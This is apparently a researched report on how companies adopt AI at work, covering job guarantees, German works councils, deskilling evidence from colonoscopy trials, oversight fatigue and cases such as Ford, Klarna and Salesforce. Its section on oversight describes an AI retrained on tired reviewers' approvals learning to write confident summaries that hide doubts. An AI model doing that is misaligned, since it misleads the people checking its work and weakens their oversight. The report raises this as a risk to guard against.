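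De Neve and colleagues expect companies that automate to go through resistance, layoffs, overload, resignations, a worse reputation and finally a shortage of future leaders. They acknowledge that AI adoption is too recent for there to be data on these long-term outcomes. Niederhoffer is also chief scientist at BetterUp, a coaching company that could benefit if employers invested more in their staff.

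Whether augmentation overtakes automation depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Suppose automating claims gains the insurer $2 million a year from the start, while redesigning the work around adjusters costs $1 million a year for two years and then gains $4 million a year. The redesign catches up after five years. If it later gains only $2.5 million a year, catching up takes 14 years, and the AI will have changed many times by then.

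### What a company can promise

An employer that wants its staff's help before those gains arrive has to offer them something now. The main options solve different problems.

| Commitment | What it gives an adjuster | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No layoffs for a fixed period | Safety to share knowledge and admit mistakes | Fear returns as the end date approaches |
| Redeployment | A job after the task disappears | The new job may be worse, or there may be too few |
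| A share of the savings | A reason to help improve the AI | It can reward cutting useful review |
| Consultation before deployment | Influence over the system's design | The company can listen and then ignore the advice |

A share of the savings is the easiest option to get wrong. If the insurer paid adjusters 10% of what it saved on review, they would earn more by checking claims less carefully. The insurer would have to wait a year or two until the cost of wrongful refusals was known, then subtract it before paying adjusters their share. Even then, a few thousand dollars wouldn't compensate an adjuster for losing the job, so sharing the savings works best alongside a promise of redeployment.

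Staff also have to believe the promise. De Neve and colleagues point to the professional services firm Aon, whose chief executive pledged during the Covid-19 pandemic that none of its roughly 50,000 employees would lose their jobs. Aon now presents its staff as central to its AI plans, and employees can judge that claim against what it did in the pandemic. The syrup maker Torani has gone 103 years without a layoff, according to *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026). Neither case shows that the commitment made AI work better, and few companies have a record like Torani's.

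Aon's current position is also conditional. Its chief administrative officer said in 2025 that AI would displace only people unwilling to learn it. That seems reasonable, but someone has to decide who is unwilling, and an adjuster with good reasons for avoiding the AI could easily be judged so. Such a promise therefore needs a written rule, like Amazon's, that doesn't count a documented objection as a failing.

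Consulting workers costs less than guaranteeing their jobs, and it can improve the system directly because adjusters know which errors matter. Stan reports that a revised EU directive will require companies to consult workers before AI layoffs, with financial penalties for those that don't.

### What German works councils achieved with robots

Germany offers the best evidence on what happens when workers have a formal say. Employees in any workplace with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council. The council can object to dismissals, and only a labour court can overrule it. The employer also has to consult the council about new technology and get its agreement on matters such as workplace monitoring and performance pay. A German insurer that wanted to plant errors among its adjusters' claims, or pay them for catching errors, would probably have to negotiate with the council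 first. *German co-determination framework for employers (As of July 2026)* (2026), a guide from the law firm Covington, advises companies to work out early which of these rights an AI project affects.

In *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025) studied plants that installed their first industrial robots between 2015 and 2018. They compared workers at these plants with similar workers elsewhere, separately for plants with and without a works council, and then compared the two results. The data covered around 18,000 employees, according to *Technologisation*, a summary by ZEW, the research institute where Schlenker works.

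Works councils raised the share of production workers who kept their jobs by about 4 percentage points. Older workers gained most, because they find it hardest to get new jobs. Councils also prevented wage cuts of about 3.5% for the most vulnerable workers. Councils made little difference to job retention where replacement workers were scarce, since employers there already wanted to keep their staff.

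The plants with councils adopted no fewer robots than those without, but they bought better ones, and their productivity grew faster afterwards. The share of their workers in training was normally about 5 percentage points higher, and the gap widened to about 15 points while the robots were arriving. Findeisen and colleagues suggest that workers who feel secure are more willing to learn skills that are useful only at their current employer.

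Nobody assigned councils to plants at random, so well-run plants may be more likely to have one. Robots also differ from AI that writes letters and decides claims, because an employer can roll out software much faster than it can install a production line.

There is little evidence on AI itself. heise online's *AI Turbo in Operation* reports that a study by the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin found employees' willingness to go along with AI often depends on whether works councils are involved. *Building Worker Voice and Power in AI Decisions* (2026) compares councils' attempts to influence AI at three German technology companies, but three companies are too few to measure an effect on jobs or productivity. A project described in the Oxford Internet Institute's *worker voice and ai adoption* aims to supply some of the first evidence, but it runs until September 2028.

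Some agreements already protect jobs from AI, such as the group-wide one that the works council at the truck maker MAN negotiated. It says that AI should relieve employees and not make them redundant. Ad Hoc News reports that the Bavarian branch of the DGB, Germany's trade union federation, gave the council an award for it in June 2026. The award was for the agreement's terms, and their effect on jobs will become clear only when MAN has an AI system that could replace people.

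### The employer's objection

An employer may reply that such terms slow adoption and protect jobs that are no longer needed. Findeisen and colleagues' explanation for the productivity gains partly supports this. They suggest councils make employers bear some of the costs of displacing people, so projects with small benefits are no longer worthwhile.

Suppose an insurer is considering three automation projects worth $50,000, $150,000 and $400,000. A works council persuades it to spend $100,000 on retraining for each one. The smallest project would now lose money, so the insurer drops it. The average value of the projects that go ahead, before retraining costs, rises from $200,000 to $275,000, but the insurer's total gain falls from $600,000 to $350,000. Productivity growth after automation can therefore be higher even though the employer earns less. The council may still be right to insist,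 because displaced workers would otherwise have borne those costs, and trained staff may produce gains that this example leaves out.

Job guarantees can also be expensive. If the insurer has 100 adjusters, soon needs only 60 and loses 10% of its staff a year, it will take about five years to reach 60 without layoffs. Meanwhile, it pays for roughly 110 years of work it doesn't need, or $6.6 million at $60,000 a year. Redeployment reduces the bill if the company has other useful work. If it doesn't, a two-year guarantee with good severance pay may be the most it can afford.

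The objection is strongest against promises to reserve a particular task for people. In the fact-checking experiment, giving people the final say on every statement would have lowered accuracy, and a similar guarantee for adjusters could hurt customers. An agreement can protect workers' employment while still letting the company change the work they do.

When negotiations are slow, staff use AI anyway, as they do when a compliance department is slow. ZEW's *Employees Use AI* reports that more than half of German employees already use it at work, mostly without their employer having formally introduced it. To avoid a long delay, the insurer and its works council could agree on a three-month trial with a few volunteers, which would give them error rates to negotiate over.

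### Can doctors lose skill after using AI?

Experienced adjusters who keep their jobs may still get worse at judging claims. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that automation takes away the routine work through which people practise, but leaves them the rare cases that need the most skill.

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of their skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined what happened to this rate at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The centres then used the AI only on some days.

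The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction so that doctors could get used to the system. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648 (95% confidence interval for the fall: 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

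Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors came to rely on the AI's markings and searched less carefully without them. But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that tiredness or lack of time could explain the drop, and doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months.

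Other details in the data add to the doubt. Even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before the AI was introduced. Something other than the loss of the AI's help may therefore have lowered detection whether or not the AI was on. Detection without the AI also fell by 15.1 percentage points among the five female doctors but by only 2.9 points among the 14 men, a drop that could easily be due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed, though these are too rare for the study to rule out an effect.

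A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill after doctors used AI in colonoscopies. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

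| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped inexperienced doctors while they had it. Their rate afterwards looks higher than before, but the difference almost disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctors did the examinations. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five points, so the trial doesn't rule out an effect nearly as large as the Polish one.

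The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors still had AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any deskilling may be temporary. Doctors who expect a marker to appear may search less carefully, then return to their old habits once the markers are gone for good. In an October 2026 review, Sánchez found direct evidence of medical deskilling after exposure to AI only in the Polish study. The risk is plausible, but one study is too little evidence to assume that every adjuster who uses AI will get worse.

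### Does oversight make people worse at oversight?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who supervises an AI agent has to follow a long series of fast steps while staying sceptical and remembering how to do the task. But working with the agent gives that person fewer chances to gather evidence and reason through problems, and a stream of approval requests wears down their attention. Over time, the supervisor gets worse at the job while the agent takes on more of it.

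They also describe how the AI could make this worse. Suppose the insurer retrains its AI on adjusters' approvals. Tired adjusters approve short, confident summaries more readily than long ones that include doubts. The AI then learns to write confident summaries, which makes the next mistake harder to notice. The insurer can guard against this by training only on claims that an experienced adjuster has decided from scratch.

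Mitchell and colleagues reject the suggestion that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, while a search engine only returns results for a person to judge. They accept that better explanations and logs would help, but say that a tired reviewer may not read them and that no interface can fix an unreasonable workload. They also reject the idea that better-behaved AI will make oversight unnecessary, because that idea relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated and current rules still require oversight.

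That last reply is weaker for a single, well-defined task. If tests show that the AI settles lost-luggage claims better than adjusters do, the insurer loses little when the adjusters forget how to do it.

The position paper tests none of its proposals. Much of the evidence it cites concerns people who let AI do their work, not people who review the AI's work. An adjuster who calls customers and works through a claim with the AI also gets far more practice than one who clicks "approve" 400 times a shift. The claim that oversight harms the overseer is therefore most convincing for the approval model, and for escalation when people see too few cases.

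### Fewer juniors who need to know more

Automation also affects where future reviewers come from. In Xu and colleagues' model of juniors and experts, the effect on juniors depends on how a company uses AI. If AI does the juniors' routine work, they have to check its answers and handle what it can't do. The company then hires fewer juniors but requires them to know more, so that they catch errors without constantly asking an expert. If AI instead helps juniors do the work themselves, or helps experts answer juniors' questions faster, the company can hire juniors who know less.

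In the model, it is also a mistake to remove layers of management too early. Suppose the insurer has 100 juniors and 10 senior adjusters, and the seniors handle 200 difficult claims a day. AI takes over routine claims, so the insurer needs only 60 juniors, but 200 difficult claims still arrive each day. If the insurer keeps its old ratio of ten juniors to each senior, it will cut the seniors to six. They can handle only 120 difficult claims a day, so the backlog grows by 80 a day. Each senior can support a larger team only later, when better AI and more knowledgeable juniors reduce the number of difficult claims.

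This is theory, but it fits some employment data. Xu and colleagues cite a study in which companies that adopted generative AI reduced junior employment by 9–10% within six quarters, mainly by hiring less, while senior employment hardly changed. But as with the payroll data on early-career workers, companies may have made these reductions only because of what they expected AI to do.

The higher requirement for juniors creates a problem over time. A company can hire people who already know the work, but someone has to have trained them. Suppose the insurer needs 18 senior adjusters, loses about two a year and takes six years to train a replacement. If it stops hiring juniors for three years, it saves money immediately and has no shortage at first. Six years after the freeze begins, a gap opens that grows to six people, a third of the team. The insurer can recruit from competitors, unless they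 have stopped training juniors too.

Collins, writing for IBM, reports that the company's chief human resources officer, Nickle LaMoreaux, tripled the number of open entry-level positions. Junior programmers there now spend less time writing code and more time with clients and other teams. LaMoreaux expects that companies "doubling down on entry-level jobs" will be the ones that do best in three to five years.

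IBM's approach resembles the use of AI to support juniors in Xu and colleagues' model, where employers can look for adaptability instead of deep technical knowledge. But Collins doesn't give the original number of positions or any results, and IBM sells AI services to companies that face the same decision. The redesigned job also risks producing junior programmers who are good at dealing with clients but don't learn to recognise bad code, because they write so little of it themselves. An insurer that moved its juniors from assessing damage to talking to customers could have the same problem.

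### Keeping people able to do the work

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do their task without AI. Adjusters can get much of this practice from checks the insurer already needs. In the earlier staffing example, they decided 120 unflagged claims a day from scratch, which took 24 hours of work in total, or just over an hour for each of the 22 adjusters. Most of these claims are easy, so the insurer should add some difficult old ones.

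Unaided practice alone may not be enough to maintain skills. The Polish doctors did about 47% of their examinations without AI after its introduction, and their detection rate still fell. If the AI caused the fall, frequent unaided work didn't prevent it. The insurer should therefore also tell adjusters how their decisions turned out, since the experiments that Berger and colleagues re-examined suggest that feedback may help people work with AI. No trial has yet shown how much unaided practice a reviewer needs.

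The insurer can test whether its own programme works by having each adjuster assess 20 old claims with known outcomes, without AI, twice a year. One person's score will vary too much to be informative, but 22 adjusters make 440 decisions between them, so a fall in the team's accuracy from 80% to 72% would be unlikely to be due to chance. Adjusters will take the test more seriously, and cheat less, if the insurer agrees in advance not to use the scores to decide whom to dismiss. Mitchell and colleagues similarly suggest that people who miss planted errors be given a break, a different task or retraining.

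Rotation can provide both rest and practice, depending on what work people move to. An adjuster who moves from approving water-damage claims to approving car claims gets a change but no practice in assessing damage. Spending one week in four handling claims from start to finish would be better. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend shifts and compulsory breaks, but offer no test of how long either should be. People who are moved too often may never learn one kind of claim thoroughly.

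The insurer could reserve a fixed number of posts for juniors, with a budget that the head of claims can't cut to meet a yearly savings target. In the example above, replacing two seniors a year means hiring about four juniors a year if half of them leave before they finish training. They can use AI while they train. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later did better on measures of colonoscopy quality, though the study covered only six doctors. In the Norwegian trial, however, inexperienced doctors improved with AI but showed no clear gain after it was removed. Juniors should therefore also decide some claims alone and discuss them with a senior adjuster.

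The number of people who need these skills depends partly on what happens when the AI stops. If the insurer paused automatic refusals, it would need about seven extra adjusters at short notice. It could use former adjusters it has moved to fraud investigation or customer service, provided they still decide a few claims every month.

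## What happened at companies that tried

Executives at Ford and Klarna admitted to mistakes in how they had used AI, but neither company went back to its old way of working. Journalists often cite the two companies as proof that replacing people with AI backfires, but the popular versions of both stories are partly wrong.

### Ford's veteran engineers

In June 2026 Ford's executives explained to reporters why they thought the company's cars had improved. Ford had relied more and more on automated quality systems, with disappointing results. Charles Poon, who runs vehicle hardware engineering, said the company had wrongly believed it could feed its design requirements into an AI and get a high-quality product. It had paid too little attention to its most experienced engineers.

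Over three years, Ford added about 350 veteran engineers, whom it calls "gray beards". They run mandatory meetings on quality problems and have reprogrammed AI tools to prevent faults earlier, according to *Ford's AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire 'Gray Beard' Engineers*, a Bloomberg report carried by SupplyChainBrain. They hold weekly design reviews, before the drawings reach a factory, to find parts that are likely to fail (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers*). They also train younger engineers.

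This differs from checking an AI's outputs one at a time. An engineer who spots a weak hose connection in a drawing prevents that fault in every car built from it. At an insurer, the closest equivalent would be a senior adjuster who corrects both a wrong refusal and the rule behind it.

Ford also kept its AI. One system uses ordinary smartphones to inspect hose and electrical connections on the assembly line. When it finds a fault, it alerts the operator, who can fix the part before it moves on. Rogelberg reports that Ford uses the system in 33 plants, with more than 1,000 cameras. As at NUMMI, a worker fixes the problem on the spot, but at Ford a camera can detect it first.

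The best-known result comes from J.D. Power's Initial Quality Study, which measures new-car quality in the first three months of ownership. In 2025 Ford ranked 10th among mainstream brands, below the industry average. In 2026 it ranked first among mainstream brands, ahead of Toyota and Honda, and only the luxury brands Porsche and Genesis did better. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that falling warranty and recall costs were worth hundreds of millions of dollars to the company.

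Ford says it added 350 engineers "through internal promotions or new talent", according to a statement quoted by Rosenholtz in *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*. Bloomberg reported that many were former employees and that others came from suppliers. In a common version of the story, Ford instead dismissed the 350, replaced them with AI and then had to take them back. The OECD's *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, gives roughly this version and lists a headline claiming that Ford "fired its best engineers".

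The 350 therefore include existing Ford employees, former employees and people who had never worked there. None of these accounts gives the size of each group or shows that any of the former employees had lost their jobs to AI.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the veterans. In 2023 Ford put engineering, manufacturing, supply chain and quality under one executive, Kumar Galhotra. It also began recognising teams that prevent problems from reaching customers, and it used AI to inspect parts. A ranking of the whole brand can't separate the veterans' contribution from the effects of these changes. Comparing parts the veterans reviewed with similar parts they didn't would be more informative.

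The timing doesn't settle the matter either. If Ford added the engineers at a steady pace, more than 200 of them had already joined when it ranked 10th in 2025. Design changes take a long time to reach finished cars, so the engineers' work may only have started to show in 2026, but the same delay would apply to the reorganisation.

Ford has a serious problem with recalls. By July 2025 it had issued 90 that year, already a record for any carmaker, and it was still the most recalled carmaker in America when it topped the quality ranking. Galhotra calls recalls a "lagging indicator" and could not say when the number would fall. His defence is reasonable, because recalls often concern cars built years earlier. But the ranking is based on a survey of the first three months of ownership, so it can't show how well the new cars will last. Rosenholtz reports that Ford was on course for fewer recalls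 in 2026, although they might affect more vehicles.

Rosenholtz also suspects that the veterans are training their own replacements. Ford attributes its success to combining AI with experienced engineers, but Farley has predicted that AI will replace half of all white-collar workers. An engineer who believes him has the same reason to hold back knowledge as an adjuster who fears for their job.

### Klarna's chatbot and its new human agents

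Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, launched a customer-service chatbot built with OpenAI's technology in early 2024. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said in CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers* that the chatbot handled two thirds of customer-service chats. He said customers were as satisfied with it as with people, and repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%. Klarna now needed a little more than 2,000 agents, down from an average of about 3,000.

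These agents worked for outside suppliers, so Klarna could cut its spending without laying off any of its own employees. It expected to pay the suppliers $40 million less than it had budgeted for the year. Klarna had laid off about 800 employees in 2022, but Siemiatkowski said that none of them worked in customer service and that the layoffs were unrelated to AI.

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost and ended up with lower quality. He wanted customers to be able to reach a person at any time. According to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), which carried the interview, Klarna was running a pilot with two agents who worked from home and logged in when it suited them, much as Uber drivers do.

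Klarna kept the chatbot and wanted the new agents to replace the few thousand outsourced ones it still used, though many people took the hiring as an admission that the chatbot had failed. In his remark about quality, Siemiatkowski may have meant the chatbot's answers, the cheap human support behind it, or both.

The chatbot's workload kept growing. At launch, Klarna said it did the work of 700 full-time agents. In a 2025 interview quoted by OODA Loop, Siemiatkowski said it was handling 1.3 million requests a month, the work of about 800 people. CXM (2025) reported that the figure had reached 853 by November 2025, and that Klarna estimated its savings at about $60 million.

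The comparison with 800 people is plausible for simple requests. It implies about 1,600 requests per person per month, or roughly one every six minutes. Customers often asked only whether they had paid a bill, which an agent could answer in that time, but a disputed charge might take an hour.

An average satisfaction score can hide poor service for customers with difficult problems. Suppose that out of 100 customers, 90 ask simple questions and 10 dispute a charge. When a chatbot answers at once, the share of satisfied customers rises from 80% to 85% in the first group but falls from 80% to 35% in the second. The overall score is still 80%. Klarna's claim at launch and Siemiatkowski's later complaint about quality could therefore both be true.

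By February 2026, Klarna was using AI for easy questions and offering human help as a "VIP experience", according to Customer Experience Dive. It recruited some of its human agents from its customers. Siemiatkowski said satisfaction with these agents was "through the roof", but gave no figures. Klarna has an escalation model, in the terms used for the insurer, and customers can also ask for a person.

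He also said that Klarna had used AI to shrink its own workforce from 7,000 to 3,000. AI can explain only part of this, because Klarna was already down to about 4,000 employees when it launched the chatbot. Roughly three quarters of the reduction came earlier, partly through the layoffs of 2022.

Klarna plans to shrink further. Fortune (2026) reports that Siemiatkowski expects fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030. He expects no layoffs because about 20% leave each year. If Klarna replaced none of them, it would have 1,920 employees in two years, so the plan leaves room for some hiring.

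At the end of 2026, Klarna was still expanding its use of AI. In November it announced a personal assistant that can find a product and buy it for the customer (Klarna, *From returns to restaurant bookings*, 2026). The same month it reported revenue of $1.01 billion and a smaller loss, but its earnings missed expectations, according to *Klarna wächst rasant* (2026).

Klarna's financial results are a poor measure of its customer service, because other items affect them much more. The company lost money in 2025 mainly because of share-based pay and credit losses, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. The credit losses alone came to 7.9 billion Swedish kronor, more than ten times the $60 million the chatbot had saved.

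### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in 2025 that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because an AI voice bot was taking some of its calls. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. Within weeks of the announcement, the bank called the decision an "error", accepted that it still needed the jobs and let the staff keep them, according to Information Age's *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (2026).

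The bot may have worked as promised. Suppose a call centre receives 50,000 calls a week and a bot takes over 2,000 of them. If customers also make 3,000 more calls that week, the staff have to answer 51,000. A manager who looks only at the bot's results will see a reason to cut jobs, even though the staff know they are busier. The bank needed to measure how much work remained for its staff before deciding how many of them it could spare.

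The mistake was fairly easy to correct because it concerned 45 people and the bank reversed it quickly. If a company dismisses thousands at once, as Block did, many may have taken other jobs by the time it notices a mistake. The union also helped, because it could pass on what employees knew about the workload and, unlike a single employee, could dispute the bank's figures publicly.

The reversal doesn't show that the 45 jobs will always be necessary. If the bot improves or calls decline, the bank could reasonably reconsider. The case also doesn't show whether customers waited longer or got worse answers in the meantime.

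### A marketing team that kept a fifth of the work

The financial services company that used AI for 80% of its marketing work always kept people to refine and check the material. Pereira and colleagues report that they protected the brand from embarrassing errors, dealt with unusual cases and identified patterns in the AI's mistakes so that it could improve.

The share of people who clicked on the company's advertisements doubled, and production took over 80% less time. In another chapter, Pereira and colleagues report a 200% increase in clicks for what appears to be the same project, which would mean clicks tripled. The improvement may well be real, but its size is uncertain.

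Neither figure shows what the human 20% contributed. The company's agencies used to take seven weeks to produce a campaign, so it couldn't use its detailed customer data. AI let it adapt advertisements to individual customers, which might have doubled clicks even if the reviewers had changed nothing. Pereira and colleagues also write that the company maintained "zero error tolerance", but this describes a standard and doesn't show how many errors customers saw.

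The company expects to reduce the human share. To find out when it can do so safely, it could keep the AI's original version of each advertisement and have a marketing expert compare a sample of originals with the edited versions, without knowing which was which. If the expert stopped preferring the edited ones, the company could drop routine editing, though it might still want someone to look for rare but disastrous mistakes.

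The executive quoted in the study on the 80/20 split, who works for an AI company, said that AI could not yet do the final 20%. Suppliers usually have a reason to exaggerate what their products can do, so this admission is more credible than a claim that people were unnecessary. But the split also makes the product easier to sell to a cautious bank, and AI has improved since the interview.

### Companies that cut staff and kept going

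Salesforce, which sells business software, is probably the best-known company to have made large cuts in customer support and continued with them. In 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said it had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 while AI agents handled about half of its customer conversations. He said customers were about as satisfied with AI as with people. Salesforce said it had moved hundreds of those employees to other jobs.

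Salesforce's plans in 2026 point towards more automation. In June, Salesforce (2026) announced that it would buy Fin, formerly Intercom, for about $3.6 billion. Fin's AI agent answers customers by chat, email and phone. Salesforce also said it would not hire more software engineers the following year. Benioff credited AI with a 30% rise in productivity, and one software migration took 13 days instead of 231, according to Tech Times' *Salesforce Will Not Hire More Software Engineers Next Year* (2026).

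Salesforce sells AI support agents, and its own support department serves as an advertisement for them, so the company has a strong incentive to report good results and avoid a public reversal. Equal satisfaction scores are hard to interpret if the AI gets the easier questions. A fair comparison would randomly assign similar questions to AI or people, then check whether the customer's problem was solved.

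Even so, Salesforce is serious evidence that companies don't always regret such cuts. People still handled half of its support conversations after the cuts, so the company had automated much of its customer support without trying to automate all of it.

In the Stanford study, a company owned by a private equity firm reported an 88% productivity gain in coding and cut its development team from seven people to three. If each developer produced 88% more, the remaining three would do the work of about 5.6 developers, so the team's output would fall by about a fifth. The cut can still be a good decision if the company has little left to build.

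An education technology company had a long list of products it wanted to build. Its engineers saved 20–30% of their time with AI. The chief executive and the chief operating officer, under pressure from private equity owners, leaned towards cutting staff. The chief technology officer argued for building the products faster, and the company kept all its engineers. Pereira and colleagues found that growing companies more often chose to expand, while owners focused on costs more often chose cuts. The effect of a productivity gain on jobs can therefore depend on whether the company has other profitable work for people to do.

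In another Stanford case, a technology services company used an escalation model without dismissing anyone. Its six security analysts were dealing with about 1,500 alerts a month, most of them false alarms, and had time to investigate only the urgent ones properly. An AI now sorts the alerts first and passes on those that need human judgement. The team covers all alerts, about 40,000 a month, using the equivalent of one and a half full-time employees. The analysts spend the rest of their time looking for hidden attackers and improving the company's defences.

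Pereira and colleagues report that a team of analysts went from resisting an AI project to promoting it. Their manager had told them that AI would take the place of additional hires, not existing staff. The analysts were also overwhelmed, so they had an immediate reason to want the system.

The reported results leave out the mistake that matters most in security, which is dismissing a real attack as a false alarm. If the AI closes 39,000 alerts a month and one in a thousand is real, analysts never see 39 attacks each month. The company could estimate how often this happens by having analysts investigate a random sample of closed alerts, and it has the staff to do so.

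### What surveys of rehiring measure

Bussewitz (2026) reports in an Associated Press article that companies now reverse AI-related cuts often enough for the trend to have a name, the "AI boomerang", though she adds that it is hard to know how common these reversals are. Several companies have published figures or forecasts, but most of them sell to employers who are hiring or reorganising.

The most useful survey is of 2,000 hiring managers by Robert Half, which earns money by finding workers for employers. According to Information Age, just under a third of the managers in the US and Canada who had eliminated a job mainly because of AI later hired someone for the same or a similar job. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) gives the figure as 29% but describes it as a share of all the companies surveyed. That would make reversals much more common, since many of those companies may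 never have cut a job because of AI.

Even with the right group, the 29% is a share of managers, not jobs. Suppose 100 managers each cut ten jobs, and 29 of them later refill one job each. The survey figure would be 29%, although only 29 of the 1,000 jobs, or 2.9%, had returned. "Rehired" can also mean that the company hired a new person for the old job, possibly on lower pay.

The reasons managers gave are more informative than the headline figure. About 40% said AI could not replace knowledge of how their organisation works, 38% had underestimated the need for human quality control, and 35% were disappointed by the productivity gains. These answers fit what happened at Ford and Commonwealth Bank, where managers overlooked work or knowledge they later found they needed. But the staffing company behind the survey has an interest in asking about the value of human skills.

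In late 2025, Forrester, a research and advisory company, predicted that employers would reverse half of all AI layoffs. This prediction is often cited as fact. Forrester also expected many companies to move the work to cheaper countries when they rehired, so a refilled job might not help the person who lost it.

Gartner, a research company, predicted in February 2026 that half of the companies that had cut customer-service staff because of AI would refill the positions by 2027 under different names. Its October 2025 survey of 321 customer-service leaders found that only 20% had reduced their staff. If the prediction came true for that group, about 32 of the 321, or one in ten, would refill positions they had cut.

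Lucy Beaumont, a vice president at SHL, a British company that sells tests and other tools for choosing staff, told the Associated Press that the boomerang was happening "in real time". She added that companies don't always publicise their reversals. This is plausible, since a company that has told shareholders it no longer needs certain people will be reluctant to announce their return. Public examples therefore give a poor idea of how common reversals are.

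Surveying workers on whether their former employer had asked them to return would be a poor way to measure how often automation fails. An employer might ask because sales have grown, it dismissed the wrong people or a union objected. A company might also suffer badly from automation without asking anyone back, if it hires abroad, gives the extra work to the remaining staff or lets customers wait longer.

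Ford illustrates both problems. A survey of workers asked to return would count an engineer who retired from Ford and later came back, even though AI had nothing to do with the departure. It would miss an engineer who came from a supplier to fix Ford's AI tools.

Employment records avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on what managers remember or choose to admit. TechSpot mentions a study of 2.4 million workers at 142 companies, which found a recent rise in rehiring. But the study covers all rehiring, and people return to former employers for many reasons. A better study would list jobs that companies cut because of AI, follow each for two years, and record whether the company refilled it and what happened to the quality of the work.

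### Changes that recur, and the problem of selection

The companies in the six best-documented cases differ widely in size and industry, but all six reported results without evidence of how much their people contributed.

| Company | What people do now | Reported result | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Review designs, train juniors, improve AI tools | From 10th to 1st in initial quality | The effect of the veterans alone |
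| Klarna | Help with harder problems, or when customers ask | About $60 million saved | Outcomes for customers with hard problems |
| Commonwealth Bank | Continue to answer calls | 45 jobs kept | Waiting times and quality of answers |
| Marketing team | Refine and check AI's work | Seven weeks cut to six hours | Errors with and without human checks |
| Salesforce | Handle about half of conversations | Support staff cut from 9,000 to 5,000 | Problems solved on comparable questions |
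| Security team | Investigate alerts the AI passes on | Alerts covered rose from 1,500 to 40,000 a month | Attacks the AI dismissed |

Companies often kept the AI and changed what people did. At Klarna and in the security team, people moved from routine cases to harder ones. At Ford and in the marketing team, they also used what they learned from mistakes to improve the AI. Improving the AI is more valuable than correcting each output separately, but it requires people who understand why an output is wrong. Jobs like IBM's redesigned entry-level ones may train fewer of these people.

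Several companies also changed course after listening to people whose knowledge the original plan had left out. Ford gave its veterans a formal role in reviewing designs, and Commonwealth Bank gave way to employees and their union. At the translation company in the Stanford study, the second recruiting system succeeded after the head of talent joined the project. A company can probably get much of this benefit earlier and more cheaply by consulting these people before cutting their jobs.

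It is less clear whether any of these companies has meaningful oversight. None of the reported results includes a catch rate, and hiring experienced people meets only one of the five conditions. Ford comes closest, because its veterans have expertise and presumably also time, since the reviews are mandatory and weekly. But mandatory reviews don't necessarily give engineers the power to block a design.

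The way these cases became public limits what can be learned from them. Ford's executives spoke to reporters on 24 June 2026, the day before J.D. Power published the ranking. If Ford had come tenth again, they would have had much less reason to talk about the 350 engineers. Pereira and colleagues included only successful projects, and journalists are more likely to write about a company that reverses its layoffs than about one whose chatbot works. An insurer therefore can't use a count of published cases to judge whether automation usually succeeds or fails.

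The effect of bringing people back is also hard to measure because companies tend to do it after an unusually bad period, when results often improve whatever the company does. For example, an insurer might have ten regional offices whose complaints vary from year to year by chance. If it adds adjusters to the two worst offices, complaints there will probably fall the next year even if the adjusters achieve nothing. Ford had good reason to act after years of expensive quality problems, but some of its rise in the ranking could also be due to chance.

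The insurer can avoid this by choosing at random which five of the ten offices get more adjusters first. If complaints and wrongful refusals then fall much further in those five than in the others, the extra adjusters are a likely reason. With only ten offices, the insurer could easily miss a small effect, so it should also compare individual claims.
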